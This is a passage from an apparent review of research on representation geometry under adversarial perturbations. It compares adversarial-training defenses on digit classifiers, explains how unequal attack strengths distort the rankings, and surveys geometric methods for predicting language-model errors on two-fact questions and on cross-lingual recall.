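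The study measured how far an attack moved the representation of each digit, relative to the typical distance between clean digits. It also checked whether the attacked digit still had its own clean version among its ten nearest neighbors. At the three larger attack budgets, one defense ranked first in accuracy under the attack used in its own training, but last on both geometric measures. The other two defenses kept their relative order. At the largest budget, in networks with the defense that ranked first in accuracy, only 30% of attacked digits still had their clean version among their ten nearest neighbors.

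But the three attacks were far from equally strong. The gradient-sign attack changes every pixel by the full budget. The attack used to train the apparent winner, which the paper calls the max-norm attack, divides the gradient by its largest entry, so only the most sensitive pixel changes by the full budget and the rest change less. At a budget of 16/255, the average Euclidean length of the change was 1.33 for the gradient-sign attack and only 0.32 for the max-norm attack. A third attack, with a Euclidean budget, averaged 0.76. The drop in accuracy, in percentage points, depends heavily on which attack we use for the comparison:

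| Attack used in training | Drop under that same attack | Drop under gradient-sign attack | Drop under Euclidean attack | Drop under max-norm attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-sign | 18.6 | 18.6 | 23.9 | 4.1 |
| Euclidean | 22.0 | 23.1 | 22.0 | 5.0 |
| Max-norm | 8.9 | 37.8 | 32.0 | 8.9 |
| None | – | 59.7 | 46.4 | 12.7 |

The networks trained against the max-norm attack do best only when each defense faces its own attack. When all three defenses face the same attack, these networks come last, whichever attack is used. The same is true at the other two large budgets. Unequal attacks therefore explain much of the disagreement, and may explain all of it over last place. Ismalej and colleagues recognize the problem but see it mainly as a reason to report geometry alongside accuracy.

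Changes in how far the representations move still don't always match changes in accuracy in size. Under the strongest gradient-sign attack, training against the max-norm attack achieved 55% of the reduction in movement that training against the gradient-sign attack did, but only 25% of the reduction in accuracy loss. This is plausible, because a representation can move less and still cross a decision boundary. The measurements also come from a three-dimensional summary of the representations, which may distort distances. In any case, researchers can use these measures only to diagnose attacks, not to predict them, because they have to run an attack before they can measure how far it moves the representations.

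### Predictions for full-size models

None of these accounts has predicted which small changes will fool a full-size foundation model. The formula of Stevinson and colleagues comes closest to such a prediction, but it requires known feature directions. In the middle layers of a large model, researchers would have to find those directions with probes or sparse autoencoders, and autoencoders trained on the same representations often produce different sets of directions. Stevinson and colleagues report only preliminary results with autoencoders.

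CLIP's final layer could be an exception. CLIP classifies images by using the embedding of each label as the direction for that class, so the directions are available without a search. Salvatore and colleagues used these embeddings to measure dimensions, but not to predict the side effects of attacks.

Geometry has had more success at predicting ordinary mistakes. *Adversarial Concept Search* studies questions that combine two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. It selects cases where a language model can answer both parts separately (who wrote *1984*, and when George Orwell was born), then measures how much the model's representations of the two parts overlap. The model should be able to combine the parts if their representations are nearly perpendicular, but the representations should interfere with each other if they overlap a lot.

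The prediction held for three language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers grouped the questions by overlap, and the correlation between a group's overlap and the model's accuracy was −0.86. They computed the overlap without running the model on the combined questions, but they used 10% of the data to choose which layer to measure.

A similar method predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in another language. It did this without translating the question, by comparing the representation of the English question with the main directions of text in the other language. On Llama-3.2-3B, this worked for every language tested. On Qwen2.5-14B, it did no better than the baseline for Chinese, perhaps because that model learned many facts directly in Chinese.

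These are predictions about models of a useful size, made before anyone tested the inputs. But they rank whole questions by how likely the model is to get them wrong, and don't identify a small change that would turn a right answer into a wrong one.
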